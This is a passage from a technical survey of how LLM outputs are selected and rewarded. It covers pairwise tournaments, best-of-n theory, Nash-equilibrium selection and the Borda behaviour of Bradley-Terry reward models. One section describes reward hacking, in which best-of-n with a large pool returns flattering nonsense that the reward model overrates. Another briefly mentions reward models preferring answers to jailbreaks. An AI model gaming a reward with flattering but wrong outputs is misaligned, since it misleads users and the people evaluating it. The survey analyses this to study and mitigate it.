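| Chess validity | 52.7% | 62.0% | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| Chess optimality (pawns) | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.52 | 1.98 |

Comparing solutions does better than approving them when both methods use the same aspects, and the gain is statistically significant at the 95% level on every task except HMMT. But the generic knockout does worse than separate approvals on all five tasks, so the aspects contribute at least as much as the pairing. Asking five different questions is more likely to catch different mistakes than asking the same question five times, because the repeated answers probably share the same mistakes.

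For GPT-5.2 on chess validity, Guan and Du also judged all 28 pairs in each pool of eight. The knockout chose a correct move on 70% of problems, and the Copeland winner was correct on 75.67%. A perfect selector would have reached 80%, since the other pools contained no correct move. Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the information in the full set of comparisons. That seems generous, because a single sample is correct 57.3% of the time, so the knockout achieves 56% of the possible improvement and the Copeland winner achieves 81%.

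The extra matches in a round-robin probably help because a correct solution can usually lose one and still finish first. The judges chose the correct solution in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If only one of eight solutions is correct, it must win three matches in a row to win the knockout, which happens with probability 0.879³ ≈ 68%. In a round-robin it plays seven matches, and if the wrong solutions are evenly matched and the results are independent, it finishes first a little over 80% of the time.

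The choice of bracket had little effect on overall accuracy. Over five random brackets per problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 68.67% to 71.33% on chess validity and from 80.67% to 84% on AIME. Guan and Du attribute this to most pools having several correct solutions, so a bad draw for one doesn't eliminate the rest. But even the highest bracket accuracy on chess validity was more than four points below the round-robin's. Different brackets can lose different correct answers but lose about as many in total.

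Two changes to the format that require fewer matches gave mixed results. Double elimination, which removes a solution after two losses, takes 14 or 15 matches and reached 72.33% on chess validity. A Swiss tournament, which pairs solutions with similar records, takes 12 matches and reached 70.33%. On chess optimality, the plain knockout did best for GPT-5.2 and worst for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The model that writes the solutions often limits accuracy more than the selection method does. With 16 solutions per problem, GPT-5.2 produced no correct solution on 57% of HMMT problems, and the tournament failed to select an available correct solution on only 1.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 72% and 12.7%, so a better selection rule could still help there.

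### When counting wins does worse

Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) report the opposite ranking in *Joint Consistency*. They used a small open model to judge many models' solutions to competition problems, and compared several rules in 12 settings. The knockout beat Copeland in all 12. On problems from HMMT in November 2025, the knockout improved from 90% to 94% as the pool grew from 10% to 50% of the available solutions, while Copeland fell from 84.1% to 68.3%.

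A likely explanation is that the rules treat repeated answers differently. Yao and colleagues' version of Copeland compares distinct final answers, so an answer shared by dozens of solutions counts no more than one that appears once. The knockout compares individual solutions, so a common answer has many entries. The most common answer was usually correct in these pools, and majority voting alone was right about 93% of the time on the November problems. A larger pool also contains more distinct wrong answers, and one of them may beat the others often enough to win under Copeland's rule.

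The results with weaker writing models fit this explanation. Copies of an answer are useful evidence when the model is usually right, but they mislead when it is usually wrong. When Yao and colleagues used only the ten lowest-ranked models on AIME, majority voting was right 43% of the time, and Copeland beat the knockout by 59.3% to 40.9%. With the thirty lowest-ranked models, majority voting was right 83.3% of the time, and the knockout again beat Copeland, by 83.6% to 63.7%.

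Yao and colleagues' own method combines the pairwise results with a separate score for each solution. At least one of its two versions was best or tied for best in all 12 settings. One version uses a kind of Borda score that averages preference probabilities within each pair of answers, so that an answer doesn't gain from being compared with many copies of a weak one.

### Comparing outputs or scoring them separately

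A pairwise tournament should also be compared with the simpler method of scoring each output once and returning the one with the highest score. Landesberg measures selection by *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that a judge achieves. Recovery is 100% for a judge that always picks the best output and 0% for one that picks at random.

| Test | Judge | Separate scores | Comparisons |
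|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of 4, 3,741 prompts, some pairs missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of 4, 40 prompts, all 6 pairs | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Best of 4, 100 prompts, all 6 pairs | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |

Comparisons did much better than separate scores in the first two tests. Separate scores did better in the last two, even though the comparisons there were full round-robins that used more than twice as many tokens. Limiting the round-robins to four comparisons per prompt, to match the compute used for scoring, raised their recovery slightly, to 73.2% for GPT-5 and 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, but scoring still recovered more.

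All four tests have limitations. The first includes 500 easy pairs that raise both figures. In the second, almost no prompt had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. The round-robin tests are small and have no error bars, so the 11-point difference over 40 prompts could easily be partly due to chance.

Landesberg concludes that comparisons can reveal information that scores miss, but only if the comparisons are accurate enough. In the large tests, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so several outputs almost always tied for the top score, and comparisons could add a lot. In the 40-prompt test, GPT-5's separate scores already achieved almost 80% of the possible improvement, which left much less for comparisons to add. Ties were presumably less common in that test. GPT-4.1-mini's scores were poor, but its comparisons were evidently no better.

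Comparisons should therefore help most when a judge gives many outputs the same score but can still tell which is better when it sees them side by side. They help less when the outputs are too close for the judge to separate. GPT-5's comparisons were right 66.3% of the time when the difference in quality was small and 94.1% when it was large. Best-of-n tends to produce pairs with small differences, since one model writes all the outputs.

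Repeated scoring is another way to break ties. In a test with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per output reduced the share of prompts with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%. It also raised the share on which the judge found the best output from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two outputs, and only when their scores were close, raised that share to 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. A round-robin of four outputs in both orders takes 12 calls.

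### One correct answer or many good ones

For a problem with one correct answer, the size of a win carries little useful information. In Chen and colleagues' first example, B is wrong however convincingly it beats C, yet a rule that averages win rates rewards B for the size of that win. Head-to-head rules fit these problems better. A knockout with each match judged in both orders is a reasonable default for large pools. A round-robin that counts wins is worth the extra comparisons when the pool is small and likely to contain only one or two correct answers, as on chess validity. If the model is usually right, the system should also take into account how often each answer appears. Head-to-head rules are a worse fit when the judge consistently prefers one wrong answer to the correct one, because an average win rate can still select the correct answer, as in the second example.

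Now suppose that A, B and C are three condolence letters, with the same probabilities as in the first example. There is no correct letter. Sixty percent of readers prefer A to B, but 90% prefer B to C, the model's usual letter, while only 60% prefer A to C. Here the margins measure how widely readers share a preference, and a knockout ignores them because it counts 60% and 90% equally as wins. The average win rate is therefore the better rule for open-ended writing, unless the pool contains so many weak drafts that the best drafts' scores differ mainly in how often they beat the weak ones.

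The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on exam questions. Guan and Du did not test long-form writing, and the closest test is in translation. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had language models compare every pair in pools of eight translations, in both orders, and scored each translation by its wins minus its losses. With Gemini-3.5-Flash as the judge, this method picked the translation that human experts rated highest for 36% of English texts translated into Russian, compared with 17.5% for the best standard automatic metric. For Chinese the figures were 20.2% and 18.2%, and a random choice would be right about 12.5% of the time. The metrics are different judges from Gemini, and weaker ones, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparing pairs. The test also didn't compare counting wins with averaging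 margins.

Repeated verdicts from a single judge at temperature 0 mostly can't provide margins, so a system that uses margins needs another way to collect them. One option is to ask the judge for a probability. In Landesberg's data, the probabilities GPT-5 stated were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for probabilities read from the model's output tokens. Another option is to use several judges or criteria and average their votes across all matches, instead of letting a majority decide each match. Guan and Du's aspects could work this way, and they also let users set their own priorities. Giving triple weight to a vote on conciseness made the chosen AIME solutions 13% to 16% shorter, and accuracy on the two mathematics competitions fell by at most three problems in any setting.

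Comparing every pair of eight drafts in both orders takes 56 calls per judge, all of which can run at once. Larger pools need shortcuts. In their competition entry, Wu and colleagues had two models write eight translations each, found the winner of each group, and then compared only the two winners with the other group's translations. This took 142 calls instead of the 240 needed to compare all 16. The shortcut works if the best translation overall is also the best in its own group, which is true of a Condorcet winner but not always of the output with the highest average win rate.

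## What best-of-n maximizes

For a given prompt, best-of-n samples its output from a probability distribution, just as the base model does, so it is also a policy. Researchers usually judge this policy by how often its outputs beat the base model's and how far its distribution is from the base model's.

### Win rate and distance from the base model

Suppose a scalar reward gives every output a different score, and the judge always prefers the output with the higher score. Draw n outputs for best-of-n and one more from the base model as the opponent. All n + 1 outputs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The opponent is the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise best-of-n wins. Its win rate is therefore

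n/(n + 1),

which is 0.889 for n = 8 and 0.941 for n = 16. A noisy judge lowers this. If the judge prefers the higher-scoring output only 70% of the time, best-of-8 wins 0.7 × 0.889 + 0.3 × 0.111 = 66% of its duels.

The KL divergence from the base model takes one more step. Let u be the share of the base model's outputs that score below the returned one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies that output's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor. Since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, the result is

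log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 1.20 for n = 8.

Many papers used this formula as an exact value. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is likewise only an upper bound on the win rate. Both bounds are close to the exact values when the model rarely writes the same output twice. But if the model writes one good output half the time and one bad output the other half, best-of-8 almost always returns the good one, which ties with the opponent half the time. The win rate is then 0.75 instead of 0.889, and the KL divergence is 0.67 instead of 1.20. The formula is also far off for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", which the model answers the same way almost every time.

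*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n achieves essentially the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. For n = 8, the optimal policy with the same KL divergence multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(9.05u) and wins 88.96% of the time, compared with 88.89% for best-of-8.

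### Beating the base model is a Borda objective

An output's chance of beating a fresh sample from the base model is its weighted Borda score, with the base model's distribution as the weights. A policy's win rate against the base model is the average of this score over the outputs it returns. So the policy with the highest win rate always returns the output with the highest weighted Borda score. Best-of-n approaches this policy as n grows if it ranks outputs by that score.

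The spread of these scores determines how much selection can help. Suppose a system draws two outputs, holds one duel and returns the winner. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that for any preference matrix, this policy beats the base model with probability

1/2 + 2 × (variance of the weighted Borda score over the base model's outputs).

If the reward is a noiseless scalar without ties, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and have variance 1/12. The formula then gives a win rate of 2/3, which matches n/(n + 1) for n = 2. In the three-output cycle, with x, y and z equally common, the variance is only 0.005 and the win rate is 51%.

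The cycle also shows how much the winner depends on the base model. In the cycle, x beats y with probability 0.9, y beats z with probability 0.6, and z beats x with probability 0.7. The table gives each output's chance of beating a fresh sample from each of two base models, counting a match against the same output as a tie.

| | Base model writes 20% x, 60% y, 20% z | Base model writes 60% x, 20% y, 20% z |
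|---|---|---|
| x | **0.70** | 0.54 |
| y | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| z | 0.48 | **0.60** |

The preferences are the same in both columns. With the first model, x is the best choice because it nearly always beats the common output y. With the second, x is the common output, and z is the best choice because it beats x. If the model wrote z 80% of the time and the others 10% each, y would be best, with a score of 0.54.

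When weak outputs are common, the outputs that beat them most reliably therefore score high. If a model usually rambles, a selector with this objective favors an output that doesn't ramble, even over one that would narrowly beat it head to head. Changing the model's instructions or sampling temperature can then change the winner even if the judge stays the same.

This dependence is reasonable if the goal is to improve on a draw from the base model, which is what the user would otherwise have received. It is harder to defend if users will compare the output with a competitor's. Zhang and Ranganath argue that any evaluation based only on preferences needs a specified opponent. They require the evaluation to rank single outputs by how often the judge prefers them to a given opponent, and to average over prompts, outputs and opponents according to how often each appears. Only a win rate against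 a stated distribution of opponents, possibly after an increasing transformation of each preference probability, meets both requirements. Someone who cares about the worst opponent rather than the average, as in the definition of the von Neumann winner, would reject the second requirement.

### When best-of-n is optimal

In practice the selector has only a learned reward model, which makes mistakes. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures success by the average true reward of the returned output, and the reward model's error by its mean squared distance from the true reward. By these measures, best-of-n falls short of the best achievable result under realistic conditions, and increasing n too far makes it worse. The paper proposes a more complicated method that penalizes outputs for moving too far from the base model.

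Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion by changing the measures of both success and error. They measure success by the win rate against the base model. The reward model's error, ε, is the probability that it orders two of the base model's outputs wrongly. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards, true or learned, counts as half a mistake. This definition suits reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but neither ε nor the output that best-of-n returns.

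The result compares best-of-n with any target policy one might hope to match. Let E(M) be the part of the target's probability that lies above M times the base model's:

E(M) = Σ max(target(y) − M × base(y), 0), summing over all outputs y.

If the target writes a certain answer half the time and the base model writes it 1% of the time, that answer contributes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to E(20) and nothing to E(50). Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most

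n ε log(1/ε) + E(n / log(1/ε)).

The first term grows with n because a larger pool gives the reward model more chances to pick an output it overrates. The second term shrinks with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain the outputs that make the target good. Sriraman and Block also prove that, for any selection method, some problems have a shortfall at least on the order of the minimum of Mε + E(M) over M. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

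The two analyses are compatible. A rare output with an enormous reward can raise the average reward a lot, but each duel it wins counts as only one win, so missing it hardly affects the win rate. When rewards are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues had already found that tuned best-of-n is optimal in that case.

However, Sriraman and Block still assume that outputs have a true scalar reward and that the one with the higher reward always wins. This rules out cycles and narrow margins, so the best output is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner against any set of opponents. Their theorem supports the efficiency of best-of-n in finding that output, but it doesn't help in choosing between the Condorcet and Borda winners when they differ.

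### Reward hacking and a simple remedy

Best-of-n depends on choosing n well, because too large an n leads to *reward hacking*, where the selected outputs score well without being good. Suppose 1% of the base model's outputs are flattering nonsense, which the reward model ranks above everything else and the judge ranks below everything else. If the reward model orders all other pairs correctly, it misorders only about 2% of pairs. The true win rate of best-of-n peaks at 82%, with n around 9 or 10. At n = 100, the pool contains nonsense 63% of the time, and the win rate falls to 37%.

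Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw n outputs, keep the top 1/M of them by reward, and return one of those at random. In the example with M = 10 and a large pool, this returns nonsense about 10% of the time and otherwise returns one of the best outputs. It wins about 86% of the time, however much larger the pool gets. The general guarantee is a shortfall of at most the order of

E(M) + Mε + 1/n,

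so extra samples no longer make the guarantee worse. Someone still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method when a steady improvement with n isn't needed. They also show that the method of Huang and colleagues can do much worse than theirs on win rate.

Similar guarantees hold against other opponents, such as the strong model a benchmark uses as its baseline. But the effect of the reward model's errors grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio between the opponent's probability of writing an output and the base model's. If the opponent often writes outputs that the base model almost never writes, L is huge and the guarantee is of little use.

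### Best-of-Nash

Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, drop the scalar reward and look for a von Neumann winner among the sampled outputs. Their first method, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

1. Draw n outputs from the base model.
2. Ask a preference model, which reads two outputs and estimates the probability that people prefer the first, about every pair. For n = 64 this takes 2,016 comparisons.
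3. Solve a linear program to find the mixture of the n outputs whose worst win rate against any of them is highest.
4. Return this mixture. To answer a user, the system draws one output from it.

Hosseini and colleagues measure a mixture's quality by its *duality gap*, which is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate exceeds 1/2. A gap of 0.10 means that no output beats the mixture more than 55% of the time. The opponent can be any output the base model could write, including outputs outside the pool.

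The guarantee depends on two quantities. One is ε, which here means the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs from the base model. The other is the *universal coverage* C, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the base model's rarest output. If n is at least 4C log(2/ε), the expected duality gap is at most

3εC.

For the three-output cycle with 60% x, 20% y and 20% z, C is 5. With an error of 0.01, the guarantee requires 106 samples and limits the gap to 0.15, so no output beats the mixture more than 57.5% of the time.

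The factor C appears because the preference model is accurate only on average over the base model's outputs. The mixture may put most of its weight on a rare output, where the errors can be much larger. For ordinary text such as essays, the rarest possible output has such a tiny probability that C pushes the bound on the gap far above 1, even though the gap itself cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is informative only when there are few distinct outputs and none is very rare.

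A better algorithm can't remove this dependence in general. Hosseini and colleagues construct a problem with K equally likely outputs, so that C = K. The preference model predicts that output 1 narrowly beats all the others. This is true in one possible world, but in another, output 2 narrowly beats output 1. The preference model's error is the same size in both worlds, so the algorithm can't distinguish them. Putting more weight on output 1 narrows the gap in the first world but widens it in the second. Any algorithm therefore has a gap of at least εC/(2√2) in one of the worlds, which is within a factor of about 8.5 of the upper bound. With a scalar reward, the corresponding limit for average reward grows only with the square root of the target policy's coverage, rather than with the coverage of the rarest output.

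### Nash Mirror Descent

The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, uses the same outputs and comparisons but replaces the linear program with self-play. It keeps two mixtures, a reference mixture and a playing mixture, which both start out uniform over the n outputs. Each round has three steps:

1. Score every output by its estimated chance of beating a draw from the playing mixture. This is again a weighted Borda score, but the opponents now come from the current mixture instead of the base model.
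2. Update the reference mixture by multiplying each output's weight by exp(score/β) and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. A larger β means smaller changes.
3. Apply the same multiplication to the new reference mixture. The result is the playing mixture for the next round. This second step is a guess that the next scores will resemble the current ones.

At the end, the method returns the average of all the playing mixtures, which approaches the von Neumann winner, as it does in sparring. In the three-output cycle with one copy of each output and β = 2, the first scores are 0.57 for x, 0.40 for y and 0.53 for z. The playing mixture then moves from equal weights to 36% x, 30% y and 34% z.

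With β = 2 and about (2 log n + 1/2)/(εC) rounds, the duality gap is at most 5εC. In the earlier example with 106 samples, this takes 197 rounds. The method's computing time grows more slowly with n than the linear program's, but both need all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. At n = 64, the 2,016 calls to a preference model will probably take much longer than either calculation.

### What the equilibrium adds in experiments

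Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, with 64 outputs per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each selected output with a reference answer in both orders, and a draw counted as half a win. They also tested a Borda rule, which returns the output with the highest average win rate in the pool.

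| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (general help) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

Selection helps a great deal, but most of the gain comes from the preference model and the 64 samples, not from the equilibrium. The Borda rule is within about three points of Best-of-Nash everywhere, and with 100 prompts such differences could easily be due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues explain the similarity by noting that the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 73.8% of pools of 64. In those pools, Best-of-Nash returns that output with certainty. The remaining quarter includes pools without a Condorcet winner and may include pools where the two winners differ.

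The test is also poorly suited to showing the advantage of a von Neumann winner, because it measures the win rate against one fixed reference answer, whereas a von Neumann winner protects against the strongest opponent. A better test would find the output that beats each method's choice most often.

In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same Qwen model on the same data. With 128 outputs per prompt, best-of-n with the reward model won 64% of the time and Best-of-Nash with the preference model won 68%, compared with 47% for the base model. The two methods differ in both the kind of model and the selection rule, so without results for a Borda rule using the same preference model, we can't tell which difference produced the four-point gap.

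### Giving one user a random answer

Barring exact ties, Best-of-Nash randomizes only if no output in the pool beats all the others. The argument for randomizing is strongest when a system serves many people who disagree. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2023) gives an example with three answers and three groups of people. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the third 3 to 2, while each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answer 1 slightly ahead, and a system that maximizes the reward gives it to everyone. The equilibrium returns answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32%. If the first group grew to 35%, the reward maximizer would switch entirely to answer 2, while the equilibrium would barely change.

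Drawing at random is fairer to the groups as a whole, but it doesn't match answers to individual users. Someone in the first group still gets answer 1 about a third of the time. If the system can find out which group a user belongs to, choosing for that user is better.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* suggests that lotteries are easier to accept when the choice recurs, as when a small group votes repeatedly on where to meet. If the choice isn't repeated often, a risk-averse voter, or a user with one important question, may prefer a sure outcome to a lottery with a better expected result.

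A random draw therefore seems acceptable when every output in the mixture is good and they differ mainly in taste, as with a birthday poem. Chatbot users are already used to getting a different answer each time. A random draw is a poor choice for a medical question, where one answer may be right and another dangerous. A cycle in the judge's preferences there suggests that the judge is unreliable, and drawing at random from its favorites doesn't correct its mistakes. Another judge or a fact check would help more.

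The system can also avoid choosing at random. It could return the single output with the best worst-case win rate, which in the three-output cycle is z, since no output beats it more than 60% of the time. Or it could show the user all the outputs in the mixture and let them pick one. There are often few to read. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which the average mixture contained fewer than four. In the worst case the list can be longer, but *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that, for preferences that come from an election, some mixture of on the order of 1/η² options has an expected payoff of at least −η against any opponent, however many candidates there are.

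## What a reward model fitted to comparisons selects

Best-of-n compares outputs to one prompt and leaves the model unchanged, whereas preference optimization changes the model using a fixed set of past comparisons spread over many prompts. The loss that developers minimize in this training amounts to a voting rule, though they rarely think of it as one. In the standard case it is Borda's rule, with opponents weighted by how often they appear in the data.

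### Why fitted rewards follow the Borda order

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference optimization, begins by fitting a reward model. Suppose the two outputs in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution u, and the judge prefers output i to output j with probability P(i,j). The reward model gives output i a score r(i) and predicts that i beats j with probability σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Training minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the reward model assigned to the judge's verdict.

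For a single pair, the slope of this loss with respect to r(i) is

σ(r(i) − r(j)) − P(i,j),

which is the predicted win rate minus the true one. If the model underrates i against j, raising r(i) lowers the loss. At the best fit, these errors must cancel out over all of i's opponents, because otherwise a small change in r(i) would still lower the loss. So for every output i,

Σ u(j) σ(r(i) − r(j)) = Σ u(j) P(i,j) = B(i,u), summing over all j.

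Each output's predicted average win rate equals its observed average win rate, which is its weighted Borda score B(i,u). The predicted average win rate of an output with score s is f(s) = Σ u(j) σ(s − r(j)). This function is the same for every output because all outputs face the same mix of opponents, and it increases with s. Since f(r(i)) = B(i,u), one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher weighted Borda score.

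The fitted model only has to match each output's average win probability, not the probability for each pair. In the four-output example, with all pairs equally common, the best fit gives b a score 1.20 above c and 1.82 above d and e. The table compares the model's predictions with the true probabilities.

| Duel | True probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| b beats c | 49% | 77% |
| b beats d or e | 100% | 86% |
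| c beats d or e | 51% | 65% |

The average for b is 83% in both columns, and the averages for the other outputs match too. But the model predicts a clear win for b in a duel that b narrowly loses. No set of scores could reproduce all three rows, and minimizing the training loss gives scores that match the averages.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline as one in which developers sample both outputs in a pair from the base model before training it further. The distribution u is then the base model's output distribution, so the reward model ranks outputs by their chance of beating a fresh sample from that model. A policy must maximize this same score to get the highest win rate against the base model.

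The argument fails if different outputs face different opponents. In the three-output cycle, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Suppose the dataset lacks one of these three pairs. The scores can then fit the other two pairs perfectly, and which output scores highest depends on which pair is missing. The reward order is x > y > z if z and x are never compared, y > z > x if x and y are never compared, and z > x > y if y and z are never compared.

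### Conditions and hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the equivalence with Borda for preference learning on language models. Rajkumar and Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014, and in 2009 Anderson and colleagues had connected Borda voting with Zermelo's ranking method, the forerunner of Bradley-Terry. The 2023 theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a reward function that can give any score to any output, and a small penalty on the squared scores. Without the penalty, the score of an output that always wins would grow without limit. With uniform sampling, the penalty doesn't change the order of the outputs.

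The theorem holds even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied cases where that model fails because of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the judge's verdict but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the judge is. In their example, a chatbot advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot.

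A Condorcet rule wouldn't help those students. With only two options, Borda and Condorcet both select the one the majority prefers, regardless of how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical usefulness ratings by least squares would recover average usefulness, but this requires ratings that are comparable across people.

They also propose a partial remedy that works with comparisons: predicting a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two goals. Penalizing outputs with widely spread scores then made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

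### Five voters and three colors

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to argue against RLHF. Five people rank three colors. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Each color gets two points for a first place and one for a second.

| | Borda points | Average win rate | Fitted reward, relative to green |
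|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 3 × 2 = 6 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Green | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.20 | 0 |

The reward model ranks red first. But three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green, so blue is the first choice of a majority and therefore the Condorcet winner. The rankings have the same structure as the earlier five-labeler example from Liu and colleagues.

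Maura-Rivero and colleagues find the choice of red counterintuitive and point out that it depends on green, since blue would beat red by three votes to two if green were not an option. But red can be defended on the same grounds as b in the four-output example, because everyone ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last.

The case against red is stronger if people might misreport their preferences. Suppose the two red supporters really prefer blue to green. If they answer honestly, blue gets 8 points, red 7 and green 0, so blue wins. If they claim to prefer green to blue, blue loses two points and red wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda equivalence gives annotators this kind of incentive. The two could not change the result under a rule that always returns the Condorcet winner, because the other three people rank blue first. Such rules can still be manipulated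 when no option has a majority of first places.

The effect of the order depends on the next stage of training, which balances reward against KL divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model picks each color a third of the time. If the weight on the KL penalty is 1, the trained model returns red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. If the weight is 0.1, it returns red about 95% of the time. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that this stage can turn a small error in the rewards into a large shift in probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the von Neumann winner is just as extreme when two options are almost tied, since it puts all its probability on the one slightly ahead.

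The fitted reward model fails to choose blue even though a reward function could rank blue first. Liu and colleagues prove that some reward function agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The five voters' majority preferences contain no cycle, and rewards of 2 for blue, 1 for red and 0 for green agree with all three. Training doesn't produce these rewards because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of each majority, and red's unanimous win over green outweighs its narrow loss to blue. Liu and colleagues conclude that RLHF without a KL penalty tends to collapse to a single response, which may not be the Condorcet winner even if there is one.

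### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues base their defense of RLHF on how developers collect the data. Usually only one person labels each pair, so the recorded share of votes is 0 or 1. They prove that with such labels, the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner if there is one.

This is consistent with the Borda result. The fitted rewards still follow the Borda order, but every entry of the preference matrix is 0 or 1, as with a judge that never changes its verdict. The Borda order therefore matches the Copeland order and puts any Condorcet winner first.

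However, the matrix now contains the labels in the dataset, and their Condorcet winner may not be the population's. Suppose a different random member of the five-person group labels each pair of colors. Red always beats green, while blue beats red with probability 0.6 and beats green with probability 0.6. The possible results are:

- Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time.
- Blue wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time.
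- The labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time, and all three rewards are equal.

So red is more likely than blue to be the Condorcet winner of the labels, although blue is the Condorcet winner of the group. Collecting one label per pair favors the population's Borda winner, as a round-robin with one duel per match favors b in the four-output example.

A real reward model probably comes even closer to the population's Borda order. Xiao and colleagues' proof lets each response have its own score, whereas a neural network learns from many prompts at once, and people label similar pairs differently. Unless the network memorizes individual labels, it has to average over them, so its predictions reflect the share of people who hold each preference. The theorem, though correct, is therefore a weak explanation for why RLHF works well in practice.

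Xiao and colleagues also suggest a change that does favor the population's Condorcet winner. Several people label each pair, and the developers fit the reward model to the majority verdict instead of the individual votes. The fit then follows Copeland's rule. If all five people vote on every pair of colors, blue wins both its comparisons, red wins one and green wins none, so the reward order is blue, red, green.

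This method takes more labels, and when opinion is closely divided, the majority among a few labelers often differs from the majority in the population. It also discards the margins, so with enough labels it ranks c above b in the four-output example, which is an improvement only if c should win.

### Rewards built from a few features

So far, the reward model could give any score to any output. Real reward models first turn an output into a list of d numbers, called an *embedding*, and often compute the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. If the embedding stays fixed during training, only the d weights can change, however many outputs there are. The fit then makes d weighted averages of the prediction errors zero, instead of one average for each output, so the rewards no longer have to follow the Borda order.

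*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) finds that such linear rewards can contradict the majority preferences even when those preferences form a consistent ranking and all pairs have the same number of comparisons. The five-voter example shows that unrestricted rewards can do this too. More worryingly, linear rewards can violate *Pareto optimality*, the requirement that a response everyone prefers to another gets the higher reward. Borda's rule never does this when each person has a consistent ranking, because the unanimously preferred response does at least as well as the other response against every third response and also wins their direct comparison.

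Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen. Their version of the counterexample places three responses in a plane, with a at (2,1), b at (1,1) and c at (0,0). Suppose two thirds of the judges prefer responses with a higher x + y, and the rest prefer a lower x.

1. The larger group ranks the responses a, b, c, and the smaller group ranks them c, b, a. So a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, each with probability 2/3.
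2. By symmetry, the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The only linear rewards that do this depend on x alone, and here the reward rises with x.
3. Now give every response a near copy, and put the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to c, since its x + y is higher and its x is lower.
4. The copy still gets a lower reward than c because its x is lower. The two responses are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the fit hardly changes.

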